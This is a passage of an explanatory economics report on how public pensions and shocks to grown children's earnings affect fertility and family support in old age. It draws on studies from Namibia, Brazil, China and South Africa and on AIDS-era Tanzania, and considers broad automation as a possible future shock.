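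Bad rains are the most familiar shock to hit many farmers at once. *Rainfall risk and fertility* (2019) compares farm and non-farm households in the same counties in the historical United States. Where rainfall varied more, farm families had more children relative to their non-farm neighbours. This effect disappeared once irrigation and farm machinery spread. The paper tests the explanation that parents relied on their children's labour when income fell. Children could help even in a drought that hit the whole farm, because their labour still had some value. Broad automation could reduce that value on the farm and in other work at the same time.

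Automation is most like a common shock when siblings do similar work, such as cleaning offices abroad. Moving to the city helps in a drought but would be of little use if city jobs had been automated too. Job losses from automation may also be permanent, unlike a drought.

The resemblance is weaker in families whose children are, say, a nurse, a farmer and a tailor, because machines would probably take over those jobs at different times, if at all. A wage cut also differs from losing all income, because if every child can give half as much as before, a larger family still provides more support than a smaller one, unlike in the formula. Only automation that left most workers with little or nothing to spare would come close to c.

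Insurance companies, like families, struggle with shocks that hit many people at once. Ray explains that farm insurance is hard to sell because many customers make claims at the same time. A national company can spread the risk of a local drought, but not of a fall in wages across the whole country. Governments are in a better position because automation, unlike drought, increases production. They could use the extra income to support old people if they were able to tax it.

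### Whether parents would see a common shock coming

Parents can respond only to risks they know about, and they often judge those risks by the previous generation's experience. Ray retells the story of Umed Singh, a policeman born in the Indian village of Rampur around 1935. His father had lost six of nine children. Umed Singh had land and a regular salary, and all his children survived, but he remained afraid of losing them until his third son was born. His eldest daughter, who grew up without such losses, said she would have three children at most.

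Parents may be just as slow to notice that their children's prospects have worsened. A couple deciding in 2030 whether to have a fourth child can see how that year's 30-year-olds treat their parents, but can't know what work there will be in 2060. Similarly, Rossi and Godard expect pensions to affect births only once young couples trust a promise of money twenty to forty years away.

Parents may also underestimate their risk if they don't recognize that their children could all lose work for the same reason. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that broad automation leaves none of the children able to provide, and that otherwise each child has an even chance of providing. The overall chance that any one child provides is then 30 per cent. Parents who see that young people often fail to find work, but attribute this to individual bad luck, would aim for seven children and believe they had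 reduced the risk of destitution to 8 per cent. The true risk would be 40 per cent, compared with 44 per cent if they had stopped at four.

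## What public pensions did to birth rates

If couples have some of their children to support them later, births should fall when a reliable pension arrives and little else changes. Comparing countries cannot show whether pensions have this effect. Rossi and Godard count eight countries in sub-Saharan Africa where social pensions reach at least two-thirds of old people. Women in those countries have about three children on average, compared with five or six in the rest of the region. But governments often introduce pensions while cities, schools and incomes are also growing. Falling births can also lead to pensions, because old people with few children need other support.

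The best evidence comes from Namibia and Brazil. Both had paid pensions to some people for decades, then extended them to nearly everyone within a few years in the 1990s.

### Namibia's unequal pensions

South Africa, which ruled Namibia until 1990, paid pensions to white residents there from 1949 and to others from 1973, but the amount depended on a person's ethnic group. In 1989 a white pensioner was entitled to 382 rands a month, a Damara to 75, a Herero or Nama to 65 and an Owambo to 55, about the poverty line of a dollar a day. Many people who qualified got nothing, because some local authorities were corrupt or inefficient and payments rarely reached remote places. In 1993–94 the share of eligible Black people who received a pension was 65 per cent in Caprivi, in the north-east, 31 per cent in the northern region of Oshana and only 15 per cent in the region around the capital.

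The Pension Act of 1992 entitled every resident over 60 to the same pension. By 1996 the government was paying 160 rands a month, three times the poverty line. That year it hired a private company to deliver the money. Guarded vehicles carrying cash machines visited a dense network of pay points each month, and the machines paid anyone whose fingerprints matched the register. The share of eligible people receiving a pension rose from about half in 1993–94 to 88 per cent in 1998 and 95 per cent in 2001.

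Rossi and Godard assume that young women judged their own prospects by what old people around them received. They estimate the pension a woman could expect by multiplying the amount due to a member of her ethnic group by the share of eligible people in her region who were paid. An Owambo woman in Omusati could expect 34 per cent of 660 rands a year, or 224 rands, which was 436 rands short of the poverty line. A Damara woman in Erongo could expect 57 per cent of 900 rands, or 513 rands, which was 147 rands short. After the reform, both could expect far more than the poverty line, so the Owambo woman gained more security.

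The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much births fell in groups that gained a lot from the reform with how much they fell in groups that gained less. Anything that lowered births equally in both, such as a nationwide health campaign, does not affect the comparison. The extra fall in the first group measures the effect of the reform, provided that births in both would otherwise have fallen by the same amount. Rossi and Godard leave out white Namibians and residents of the capital's region because their births were already following a different trend.

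In 1992 the total fertility rate was just above six in the poorly covered north and just below five in the better-covered regions. Both were high-fertility by today's definition. The gap shrank to 0.3 by 2000 and disappeared by 2006. After adjusting for wealth, urbanization, schooling, child mortality, AIDS and other differences, Rossi and Godard estimate that the reform reduced births per woman by about 0.65 more in the less protected half of the groups than in the other half. Estimates based on completed fertility are similar, at 0.5 to 0.75, so women were not just postponing births.

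They also divide the groups into three sets by the share of old people who had been getting a pension. Completed fertility fell by about one child more where the share was only 30 to 40 per cent than where it was 40 to 50 per cent. Where the share was higher still, fertility did not fall detectably less than in the middle set. They conclude that basic protection lowers births a good deal and that further increases make no detectable difference.

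Older women, above all those in their thirties, responded by stopping having children sooner, while women under 25 hardly changed their behaviour. Women in the north also began to say they wanted smaller families, and more of them said they wanted no more children. The share of births that mothers called unwanted or mistimed did not fall, so better contraception is an unlikely explanation.

### Could independence explain the fall in Namibia?

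The pension reform came soon after independence, which brought many other changes. Rossi, in *Can pensions impact fertility in Africa?*, says that the birth rate in her sample fell from almost six children per woman to four in a decade, and attributes at least one child per woman of that fall to pensions. The rest had other causes, some of which could have affected the north more than other regions.

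The most obvious alternative explanations, urban growth and falling poverty, should have lowered births more in the regions that already had better pensions, because cities grew faster and poverty fell faster there. The gaps in fertility between town and country, rich and poor, and more and less educated women did not close in the 1990s, so Namibia was not simply becoming more uniform. The number of women in work did not catch up in the north. The government discussed land reform and compulsory schooling but put little of either into practice.

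Political change is harder to rule out as an explanation. The Owambo, who live mostly in the north, became the dominant group after independence and may have gained in ways that the data do not record. When Rossi and Godard allow Owambo births to follow their own path, the estimated effect on yearly births drops by more than a third and is only weakly significant, but the estimate for completed fertility does not drop. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is less certain.

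Migration does not seem to explain the result. Of the women interviewed in 2000, 28 per cent had moved in the previous ten years, now that apartheid's restrictions had ended. But migrants had about as many children as other women in the same regions. Excluding migrants gives an estimate that is the same size but much less precise.

The small number of separate comparisons is a bigger limitation. All women of one ethnic group in one region had the same expected pension, so the 141,637 yearly observations come from only 35 groups. The analysis of completed fertility uses 1,798 women in 28 groups. Rossi and Godard repeat the analysis using only differences in coverage between 12 regions and again find a clear effect, but with so few regions the usual formulas tend to understate the margin of error.

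The finding that further increases had no effect is only weakly supported. For completed fertility, the estimated difference between the best-protected groups and the middle ones is 0.5 births, with a standard error of 0.72. This is compatible with no difference, but also with every extra rand lowering births by the same amount. The difference of a whole child between the worst-protected and middle groups is also surprising, because their expected pensions differed by only about 110 rands a year, a sixth of the poverty line. Perhaps the lowest pensions mattered most because they left parents with almost nothing. The places with the worst pensions may also have been neglected in other ways that independence remedied, which would be another explanation.

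The timing also has two possible explanations. The gap in births began to close when the Pension Act passed in 1992, four years before the cash machines arrived. Women may have believed the new government's promise at once, or something else that came with independence may have begun to lower births in the north. Before 1992 the groups had similar birth trends, which Rossi and Godard can trace back to 1985 for women up to 35.

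### Brazil's pension for farm workers

Brazil's reform was larger. Until 1991 a farm worker needed proof of formal employment to get an old-age pension, and about 95 per cent of rural workers had no formal job. The pension paid half the minimum wage from the age of 65, and only one person per household, usually the husband, could receive it. From July 1991 women qualified at 55 and men at 60, each in their own right, and the pension rose to the full minimum wage. They did not need to have paid contributions. A union, a government office or a church could confirm that someone had worked on the land.

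Danzer and Zyska (2023), in *Pensions and Fertility*, compare rural workers with urban workers, whose pensions hardly changed. They measure the size of the reform by the change in pension wealth, the present value of the pension payments a person can expect. Pension wealth more than tripled for rural workers. The table shows the average number of births per 100 women aged 15 to 44 in surveys from 1981 to 1999.

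| | Rural women | Urban women |
|---|---|---|
| Births a year before the reform | 14 | 9 |
| Births a year after the reform | 11 | 7 |
| Change in number | −3 | −2 |
| Change in per cent | −21% | −22% |

Births per 100 women fell by about one more in rural areas than in urban areas. After adjusting for other differences between the women, Danzer and Zyska estimate the effect at 0.9 births per 100 women, or 8 per cent of the births that rural women would otherwise have had. As in Namibia, younger women did not respond. Among women aged 30 to 44, yearly births fell by 24 per cent, and the fall was steepest after 40.

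Danzer and Zyska expected older women to respond more strongly than younger women. An older woman knows which of her children have survived and what they are like, and she may already have as many as she wants. She will also receive her pension sooner. At the 12 per cent interest rate they use, a payment due in ten years is worth 32 per cent of its amount today, while one due in thirty years is worth 3 per cent. But older women also responded more strongly to the same percentage increase in pension wealth, so the wait for the money does not fully explain the difference.

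The number of children a woman already had made a large difference:

| Children already born | Change in the chance of a birth that year |
|---|---|
| None | +10% |
| One | No clear change |
| Two | −10% |
| Three | −19% |
| Four | −29% |
| Five or more | −23% |

The share of women who never had a child did not rise. This fits the idea that parents want their first children mainly for their own sake and later ones partly for security. The increase among childless women is harder to explain by pensions. It may mean that other influences also differed between rural and urban women.

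Births fell by 18 per cent among women who already had a son but did not clearly fall among those who had only daughters. Brazilian families usually leave land to a son. Danzer and Zyska suggest that women without a son kept trying for one, since a pension could replace a child's financial support but not provide an heir.

Many women chose sterilization to keep their families small. In the ten years after 1986, sterilization rose by 104 per cent in rural areas and by 33 per cent in towns. A woman who has been sterilized cannot easily have more children if the pension later fails.

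### How much of Brazil's decline was due to pensions

Danzer and Zyska check most of the other changes in Brazil around 1991 that might explain the fall in births. Marriage rates were stable in both groups, and women's schooling rose at a similar pace. Child mortality fell faster in towns, which should have lowered urban births more. Knowledge of modern contraception was already widespread in the 1980s, and the main reform of family planning services came in 1997. Danzer and Zyska also adjust their estimates for tariff cuts and for the spread of television soap operas that showed small families. When they compare urban workers with and without formal jobs, they find no difference in how births changed, so the fall was specific to rural workers and not common to all informal workers.

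Migration is a smaller problem than in Namibia because the pensions and the comparison both depended on occupation. A woman who moved to town but kept farming would still count as rural. But many women had no recorded job, so Danzer and Zyska often had to classify them by the occupation of the head of the family. Other ways of classifying them give similar results.

The main estimates allow for similarities among women within each of the 26 states. Grouping women into 60 smaller areas instead makes little difference to the results. A stricter test uses only two averages for each group and state, one from before the reform and one from after it. In this test, the effect remains clear for older women but is slightly weaker for women as a whole.

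The 8 per cent estimate is also open to doubt because it assumes that, without the reform, rural and urban births would have fallen by the same number. The last row of the table of yearly births shows that rural births fell by more than urban births in number but by about the same percentage. The gap in yearly births stayed roughly constant in the 1980s, which supports the assumption. The result for women aged 30 to 44 depends less on it, because their births fell by more than 30 per cent in rural areas and most of that drop was in excess of the urban one.

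The long-run estimate depends much more on the assumption. In the early 1980s, rural women had about 7.1 children by the age of 45 and urban women had 4.8. Both figures had fallen by about one by 1991, so the gap was still 2.3. By 2010 they were 3.6 and 2.3. The gap had narrowed by 1.0, or by 1.3 after Danzer and Zyska adjust for schooling, marriage and work, and they attribute this adjusted narrowing to the pension. But rural and urban women both had about 40 per cent fewer children in 2010 than in 1991. If rural families would have shrunk by the same percentage as urban ones without the pension, the pension would account for little of the narrowing.

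Danzer and Zyska advise caution about their long-run results. Brazil introduced Bolsa Família, a large programme of cash payments to poor families, in 2004, and a financial crisis followed. The sample also has fewer women in the last years, and the decline seems to level off after 2010. The response of older women in the 1990s is much firmer evidence than the figure of 1.3 children.

### Rural China

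China's New Rural Pension Scheme spread from county to county between 2009 and 2012. It paid people over 60 at least 55 yuan (about $9) a month, or 28 per cent of the median rural income per person. Studies of its effect on births have produced conflicting results.

Guo, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Public pensions and family dynamics*, compare counties that joined the scheme earlier with those that joined later, using urban residents as a further control. They find no evidence that the scheme changed the number of births, and attribute this to China's limits on family size. But the share of newborns who were girls rose by 2.8 percentage points. Sons traditionally look after their parents in rural China, and many couples had been using sex selection to make sure they had one. The pension may have made having a son less important to couples who could not choose how many children to have.

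Shen, Zheng and Yang (2020), in *The fertility effects of public pension*, find that the scheme reduced the number of children, especially second births. They followed married women aged 20 to 45 from 2010 to 2014 and compared those who joined with those who had no pension. But joining was voluntary, and women who plan for old age may also plan smaller families. The effect was largest among younger, better-educated and richer women, who should need their children's support least. In Namibia and Brazil, younger women hardly responded to pensions. This suggests that at least part of the difference came from which women chose to join, rather than from the pension itself.

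The null result from China is also inconclusive, and China is a poor test of what would happen in Niger or Chad. Shen and colleagues point out that the one-child rule was weakly enforced in the countryside, and that most provinces allowed a second child if the first was a girl. So some couples could have chosen to have fewer children. But few could have had the fourth or fifth child that Brazilian women gave up, and the pension was small.

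### Mexico, Italy, Germany and Australia

The older evidence mostly points the same way but is weaker. Nugent and Gillaspy found that the number of children per woman in Mexican municipalities fell more between 1960 and 1970 where social security expanded more. Rossi and Godard object that the pensions were introduced alongside a family planning programme. They have similar doubts about a study of an earlier rural pension in China, because that pension began in villages that were unusual in other ways.

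An experiment in South India came closer to a direct test. Women received money for each year in which they did not have a baby, in an account they could not use until retirement. Births fell, but the sample was small, the women who received the money were better educated, and assignment was not random. Unlike an ordinary pension, the scheme also paid women directly for not having a baby.

Italy's pension reforms of 1992 and 1995 provide a test in reverse, because they cut the future pensions of some workers and left others unaffected. Billari and Galasso found that the workers who lost out went on to have more children, which suggests that even people in a rich country with very low fertility may treat children as partial insurance. Italian parents could still expect their children to find work, though, so the finding is weak evidence about a country where children's prospects get worse.

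Bismarck's government passed a workers' pension law in Germany in 1889, when births were beginning a long decline. According to Shen and colleagues, Fenge and Scheubel (2013) found in *Pensions and fertility* that the pension was associated with lower fertility. German industry and cities were also growing quickly in those decades, so the pension's effect is hard to isolate.

Pensions can also raise births. A grandmother with a pension can stop work and look after grandchildren. Australia gradually raised the age at which women qualify for its public pension from 60 to 67, and Akyol and Atalay (2025), in *Intergenerational Impacts of Pension Reforms on Fertility*, study how this affected the families of the women's daughters. The e61 Institute (2025), which published the research, reports that a grandmother's eligibility raised the average number of children per daughter from 1.47 to 1.56,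 with a larger effect in poorer families.

In Namibia, the pension lowered births less than half as much among women who lived with someone over 60 as among other women. Rossi and Godard suggest that the pension made the whole household richer, which partly offset the reduced need for children. In countries where most old people live with their families, a new pension might therefore lower births by less than it did among Namibian women who lived apart from the old.

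### Why parents have to trust the pension

A pension leads couples to have fewer children only if they trust it, and that decision is hard to reverse. A woman who decides against a fifth child at 35 can't have one at 60 if the government has stopped paying.

People in both Namibia and Brazil had good reasons to trust the pensions. Namibia already had a pension system, a fairly strong rule of law and a new government committed to equal rights. Brazil had written the pension into its constitution, which made it hard to abolish. Qualitative research cited by Danzer and Zyska found that most Brazilians learned what the reform meant by watching older relatives get paid. More than two million rural people had started receiving pensions by 1994, and 93 per cent of rural households reported little or no difficulty in applying. Brazilians interviewed in 2012 said they had considerable distrust of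 their political and legal institutions but still trusted the pension.

China's scheme had stricter requirements for young people. Those under 45 had to pay in for at least 15 years to qualify, and in 2015 only about half of people aged 30 to 44 were enrolled. Some rural residents did not know that the scheme had reached their county. These factors may also help explain why Guo and colleagues found no effect on the number of births.

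Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda had small social pensions that reached fewer than a quarter of old people. From their results, Rossi and Godard predict that women there would have about one child fewer if the pensions covered at least half of old people and paid at least a poverty-line income. For countries with no social pension, their version of the safety-first model allows a fall of up to two children per woman, from seven to five, though they call this speculative. Both predictions assume that parents trust the new pension as much as Namibians did. In a country where civil servants often go unpaid, birth rates might not fall until a whole generation of old people had received the money.

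### Replacing children's support and removing it

A pension and automation could both make parents rely less on their children, but for different reasons. A pension gives parents another source of income, and their children can still help. Automation without public payments could leave children unable to help and parents with nothing to replace that support.

The table shows the difference for the mother of four in the example of common shocks, who has $100 a year of her own. It gives her income in old age and how much a fifth child would add to her well-being at that age, measured as before. The pension is $300 a year.

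| Each child gives | Income without a pension | Gain from a fifth child | Income with a pension | Gain from a fifth child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $300 | 0.15 | $600 | 0.08 |
| $25 | $200 | 0.12 | $500 | 0.05 |
| Nothing | $100 | 0 | $400 | 0 |

The reforms in Namibia and Brazil moved parents from left to right along the top row of the table, whereas automation would move them down. No pension study has observed a downward move, because grown children in both countries could earn about as much after the reform as before it.

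The studies still help in judging how much automation could affect births. In Namibia, the wish for support in old age seems to have accounted for roughly one birth in every five or six. If automation left children unable to support their parents, and parents foresaw this, births might fall by a similar amount. This inference assumes that parents would stop having children for old-age support once children could no longer provide it.

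The pension studies do not show whether births would rise or fall if automation reduced, but did not eliminate, the support children can give their parents. In the table, halving each child's support makes a fifth child slightly less valuable. In the safety-first model, parents respond to weaker support by having more children. Both models predict that a pension lowers births, so evidence that pensions did so cannot show which model is right about automation.

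The evidence applies more directly to automation combined with a pension, because parents would then receive the same kind of promise as in Namibia. A pension would lower births most while children could still give their parents something. Once children could give nothing, a pension would no longer affect the old-age reason for having them, as the bottom row shows. The mother would have the same reason to stop at four children whether she expected to live on $100 a year or $400, so a fall in births after automation would not be evidence that old people were provided for.

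## Who supports whom when pensions arrive or adult children lose work

When an old woman starts receiving a pension, her children may send her less money. She may also spend part of the pension on her grandchildren, or on a son who has no job. Who gains from a pension, and who loses when grown children can't find work, therefore depends on how the family responds.

### How much less children give

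Economists call it "crowding out" when children give their parents less because the state gives more. Nikolov and Bonci (2020), in *Do Public Program Benefits Crowd Out Private Transfers in Developing Countries?*, warn that new public benefits could displace the informal protection families already provide.

South Africa's government raised pensions for Black residents steeply in the early 1990s. Jensen (2004), in *Do private transfers 'displace' the benefits of public transfers?*, found that each rand of pension reduced the money old people got from children living elsewhere by 0.25 to 0.30 rand. Most pensioners received 370 rand a month in 1993. At Jensen's rate, their children gave them 93 to 111 rand less, so the parents were still about 260 to 280 rand better off. The children could spend the money they kept on their own rent or school fees.

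If children had been giving just enough to bring their parents up to a fixed standard of living, gifts would probably have fallen further, because the pension alone was about twice the typical rural income per person. But an average like Jensen's can also include children who had nothing to cut because they were sending nothing before the pension.

Crowding out was much stronger in South Korea. In *Do public pensions crowd out private transfers to the elderly?*, Jung, Pirog and Lee (2016) studied the 1999 expansion of the public pension to self-employed and unemployed people. Old people who received the pension spent no more than before, either in total or on food, because their relatives gave them less. But the relatives visited, called and advised them more. Gifts fell most among better-educated old people and those living alone or with only a spouse. Most old people in high-fertility economies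 have little schooling and live with other relatives, so South Africa is probably the better guide.

Neither these two studies nor the research on pensions and births measured what happens when the children's own earnings fall. A son who lost his job might no longer give his mother anything, and might instead ask her for a share of her pension.

### Pensions and the custom of staying with parents

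Many societies have a rule about which child stays with the parents after marriage and looks after them. Of 1,265 ethnic groups in a standard anthropological record, 69 per cent traditionally gave this role to sons and 16 per cent to daughters. Bau's *How pension plans changed kinship traditions* examines whether pensions weakened these customs in Indonesia and Ghana.

Indonesia greatly expanded its pension system in 1977. Many people evaded the scheme at first, and enforcement was probably better near a pension office. Bau therefore compared women young enough to grow up under the scheme with older women, in places with more and fewer offices. The comparison included ethnic groups with and without a tradition of daughters living with their parents after marrying. In groups with this tradition, women with more exposure to the scheme were less likely to follow it.

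These women also received less schooling. Parents who expect to live with a daughter share in what she later earns, which gives them a reason to educate her. Daughters in these groups normally got 0.22 to 0.36 more years of school, relative to their brothers, than daughters in other groups. The pension reduced that advantage. Bau found the same pattern for sons in Ghana, which introduced a pension plan in 1972. In groups where sons traditionally stayed with their parents, those who grew up under the plan were less likely to do so as adults and less likely to finish primary school.

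The two countries differ in religion and in which child stays with the parents, so their similar findings are unlikely to be a coincidence. The findings also support one result from Le and colleagues' model of Indonesian families, in which children got less schooling when parents no longer expected support from them.

Rural China seems to have moved in the same direction. A VoxChina summary of research on the country's New Rural Pension Scheme describes a shift from family care towards state payments.

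If pensions weaken the custom of family support, a pension that later failed would be more dangerous than never having had one. A daughter who grew up expecting the government to provide for her parents may have settled far away, in a house too small to take them in. This is an inference, because none of these studies observed a pension failing.

### Pensions that reach grandchildren

More than a quarter of Black South African children under five lived with a pensioner in 1993. In *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, Duflo (2003) used a survey of 9,000 households from that year to find out whether the pension improved these children's nutrition. They came from poorer homes, so comparing them with all other children would have been misleading. Duflo instead compared children living with someone just old enough for the pension (60 for women, 65 for men) with children living with someone slightly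 too young.

When a woman received the pension, girls in the household gained 1.19 standard deviations in weight for their height, enough to move a girl from the middle of a well-nourished population to above 88 per cent of it. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 0.4 to 2.0 standard deviations. Boys gained little, and pensions paid to men had no clear effect on girls or boys.

Duflo tested whether the pension helped children by looking at their height, which depends on nutrition since birth. Older children had lived most of their lives before the pension expanded, while the youngest had lived a larger share of theirs after it. If the pension helped, the youngest children in pensioners' homes should have been taller for their age than the older ones. Among girls living with a female pensioner, the youngest were taller for their age by 1.16 standard deviations.

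The evidence that pensions benefit children is stronger than the evidence that it matters whether a grandmother or a grandfather receives them. *The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation* also finds that children fare better when a pension gives women more say over spending. But *Pension Income and the Well-being of Children and Grandchildren* (Hamoudi and Thomas, 2005) finds that pensions paid to men were associated with more spending on girls and on health care.

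Sharing a pension also leaves less for the old person. In Duflo's study, young children who lived with a woman of pension age were in households of 10.5 people on average. A pension of 370 rand divided equally among that many people comes to about 35 rand each.

### South Africa's jobless adults and their parents' pensions

South Africa has had mass unemployment for decades. Klasen and Woolard (2009), in *Surviving Unemployment Without State Support*, put the rate at around 30 per cent, and higher in the countryside. The national rate was still above 30 per cent in 2025. When Klasen and Woolard wrote, almost nobody without work could claim unemployment benefit. Since 2020 the government has paid a small grant to poor adults without jobs, but it is less than a fifth of the old-age pension.

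Klasen and Woolard used household surveys from 1993 to 2006 to study how people lived without a wage or benefits. Many young adults put off setting up their own homes, sometimes for decades. Others gave up their homes and moved in with parents or other relatives, whose pensions and remittances helped support them. Some of these moves took people further from jobs, and some unemployed people had no relatives to turn to.

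The pension can support several people because it is large by local standards. In 2000 it was about equal to the median income of Black earners aged 20 to 50, according to Hamoudi and Thomas. It was the only income for the typical rural Black household that received one. *Effects of pension eligibility expansion on men’s memory decline and dementia probability* reports that the monthly payment had risen to 2,090 rand (about $110) by the early 2020s. Men now qualify at 60, like women.

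Economists disagree about whether pensions cause the adults who live with pensioners to work less. Bertrand, Mullainathan and Miller (2003), in *Public policy and extended families*, found that working-age men who lived with a pensioner worked less. Hamoudi and Thomas doubt that the pension was the cause, because they found that adults living with someone of pension age were shorter and had less schooling than adults in comparable homes. A new pension cannot change an adult's height or past schooling, so people with poorer job prospects must have been more likely to move in or stay. Some may have come to look after the pensioner, who could now afford to support them.

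*Labor Supply Responses to Large Social Transfers* (Ardington, Case and Hosegood, 2007) followed the same households before and after someone gained or lost a pension. It found that gaining a pension increased employment, mainly because adults left to work elsewhere. The pension paid their costs until they could support themselves, and grandmothers looked after their children.

The results can differ because a survey of one household misses the people who have left it. Suppose a woman has three grown children at home, one of whom has a job. When her pension arrives, that child and one of the others move to Johannesburg, and both find work there. The number of her children in work has risen from one to two, but a survey of her household would include only the jobless one. Ardington and colleagues counted the migrants and compared each household with itself over time, so their result is more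 convincing. But it depends on there being jobs to migrate to. If automation had removed those jobs as well, the pension would mostly support people who stayed at home.

When old people give money to younger relatives, those relatives may nurse them, fetch water and keep them company in return. But *Social support receipt as a predictor of mortality* describes growing demands on pensioners in rural South Africa, where some relatives expect them to pay for help.

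The pension also does not reach some of the people who need it most. In one rural district in 2010, only 80 per cent of those old enough said they received it. *Who Benefits—Or Does not—From South Africa’s Old Age Pension?* finds that the rest tended to be poorer, in worse physical condition and in smaller households. Older people with few relatives at home were therefore also less likely to receive the pension.

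South Africa is the closest existing case to automation at home with public payments, but it is much richer than Niger or Nigeria and can pay for pensions by taxing people and firms that are still doing well. Its families are also unusually scattered, partly because apartheid barred many migrant workers from bringing their wives and children with them. Few adults there can fall back on a family farm. Displaced workers in Niger would more often go back to farming or petty trade, so they would earn less, but fewer would be counted as unemployed.

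### Old people who lost adult children to AIDS

In countries without pensions, the AIDS epidemic is the best evidence on what happens when old people lose the support of grown children, because it killed mostly working-age adults. *AIDS and declining support for dependent elderly people in Africa* (Kautz, Bendavid and colleagues, 2010) used surveys from 1991 to 2006 covering 123,176 people aged 60 and over in 22 African countries, including Niger, Chad and Nigeria.

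For each extra AIDS death a year per 1,000 people, the share of old people living without any adult aged 18 to 59 rose by 1.5 percentage points. In a country with five such deaths per 1,000, the increase would be between 7 and 8 points. The share living with only young children rose by 0.4 points for the same increase in deaths. Kautz and colleagues estimate that in 2006 between 582,000 and 917,000 old people in these countries were living without a working-age adult because of the epidemic.

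These are correlations. Kautz and colleagues adjusted separately for lasting differences between countries and for changes over time, with similar results, but could not adjust for both at once. Their data on who lived with whom also do not show how much money or care an old person received.

In *The elderly and AIDS*, Dayton and Ainsworth (2002) studied old people's daily lives in Kagera, a farming region of Tanzania with many AIDS deaths. Interviewers visited 757 households four times between 1991 and 1994. The table compares people over 50 in households where an adult aged 15 to 50 died with those in other households. Low weight means a body mass index below 18.5.

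| Share of people over 50 who | Before a death | After a death | No death, first visit | No death, last visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived with no adult aged 15–50 | 6% | 20% | 18% | 23% |
| Did housework in the past week | 48% | 56% | 53% | 51% |
| Farmed in the past week | 66% | 66% | 75% | 75% |
| Worked for wages in the past week | 16% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| Had low weight | 28% | 18% | 30% | 29% |

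The old did not make up for the loss by farming more or earning more. Most of them were already farming, so many may have had little time or strength to spare. Other relatives may also have taken on the work or sent more money. The groups that suffered a death had only about 50 old people each, so most of the changes in the table could be due to chance. In a separate analysis of the same survey, Beegle found that people aged 51 to 65 spent almost four more hours a week on chores and care after a death.

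Older people were thinnest while their household was supporting a sick adult, and they regained weight after that adult died. A more detailed analysis by Ainsworth and Dayton confirmed this. More than a third of those who died had joined the household in their last six or seven months, many apparently coming home to be looked after. HelpAge's *Mind the gap* cites surveys from seven African countries in which older people were caring for about 40 per cent of people living with HIV.

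A healthy adult who loses his job needs no nursing and can help on the farm, so he is less of a burden on his parents than a dying one. But he still needs food, and he may stay for decades. Long-term joblessness could therefore affect parents more like a mild but lasting version of the illness than like the period after a death. The poorest would be least able to cope. In Kagera, 38 per cent of old people in poor households with no death already had low weight, a larger share than in the households about to lose someone.

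Public money seems to have eased the hardship where it was available. Ardington, Case and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of AIDS on Intergenerational Support in South Africa*, found that old people in Cape Town who were raising orphaned grandchildren received substantial public and private money. Their households spent it much as other old people's households did.

### When money from a distant child stops

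About half of the old people in Kagera who lost a grown child lost one who lived elsewhere. Such a death can end remittances without changing who lives in the parents' house, so the comparison in the table does not capture it. Automation abroad could also end remittances if a migrant child loses work.

How much support a parent loses depends on which child loses work, because migrants often earn far more than their siblings. Suppose a mother has four children. A daughter who cleans offices in Paris sends her $120 a year, and three sons in the village give her $20 each. If the daughter loses her job, the mother loses two-thirds of her support even though three of her four children are still working. To replace the money, each son would have to triple what he gives.

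In some places, hardship had weakened adult children's support for their parents before AI. *The relationship of living arrangements and depressive symptoms among older adults* cites research suggesting that poverty has left younger adults in sub-Saharan Africa less able to provide for their parents.

### How many old parents each earning child supports

A simple ratio shows how family size and employment combine. If a couple has n surviving children and a share e of them are in work, the number of old parents per earning child is

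2/(n × e)

If a couple has six children and 90 per cent of them are in work, there are 2/(6 × 0.9), or 0.37, parents per working child. This ratio doubles to 0.74 if the couple has three children with the same employment rate, or six children with 45 per cent in work.

| Surviving children | 90% in work | 60% in work | 45% in work | 30% in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
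| 4 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 1.48 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.22 | 3.33 |

Suppose each old parent needs $200 a year and each working child earns $1,500. With 0.37 old parents per working child, supporting the parents takes about 5 per cent of a working child's earnings, and with 0.74 it takes about 10 per cent. If automation also halved the earnings of those still in work, it would take about 20 per cent.

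Halving the number of children and halving their employment rate leave the same number of earners per parent, but lower employment is harder on the family. Three children at 90 per cent employment and six at 45 per cent both include 2.7 earners on average, but the smaller family has 0.3 children without work and the larger one has 3.3. Counting two parents and the jobless children, each earner has 0.9 people to support in the smaller family and 2.0 in the larger one. If the siblings' chances of being out of work are independent, the chance that none of them is earning is about 3 per cent in the larger family and 0.1 per cent in the smaller one. A shock that affected all the siblings would make it higher.

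The ratio also does not distinguish mothers from fathers. In Kagera, women over 50 had 4.5 living children on average and men had 8.9, probably in part because some men had children with more than one woman. More than half of the women were widows. A widow needs less than a couple does, but she may have fewer children to turn to than her husband had. Nine per cent of the women had no living children, so higher employment among young people would not have given them support from a child.

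### People who have already had their children

Couples who are still planning their families can respond to automation by having more or fewer children, but most people now aged 30 to 60 have less choice. In the invented country with a total fertility rate of 5.0, the average woman has had about three of her five children by 30 and 4.7 by 40. At 32 she can still decide against a fifth child, but by 50 she cannot have more children or recover what she spent on those she has.

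A woman who is 45 in 2026 will be 65 in 2046. If she had her children between the ages of 20 and 40, they will then be 25 to 45, which is when she would expect the most help from them. If broad automation arrived in the 2040s, it would affect their work just as she began to need their help. She may also have paid for years of school to prepare them for office jobs that no longer exist.

Already having a large family would protect her against a moderate loss of jobs. If employment among her six children fell from 90 to 45 per cent, she would be in the same position as a mother of three whose children mostly had work. A younger woman who stopped at three would face a ratio of 1.48 at 45 per cent employment. If nearly all jobs disappeared, however, the larger family would mainly mean more people to feed.

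The older woman can still keep her land, save a little, go on working and steer her younger children into different trades. A 60-year-old has less time to do these things. A pension would help both as soon as the government began paying it.

The pension amount would have to allow for sharing. Suppose each parent in the family with six children and 45 per cent employment receives $300 a year. If the parents share their $600 with the 3.3 children who have no work, each person gets about $113, unless the other children contribute. In the family with three children and 90 per cent employment, sharing the same pensions in this way gives each person about $260.

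## Schooling, jobs for young adults and the timing of births

Young adults who have not yet started a family can respond to automation in more ways than their parents. They can study longer or leave school early, marry earlier or later, and have more or fewer children. These choices, and their parents' choices about school fees, depend partly on the work they expect to find.

### Office jobs for young women in Indian villages

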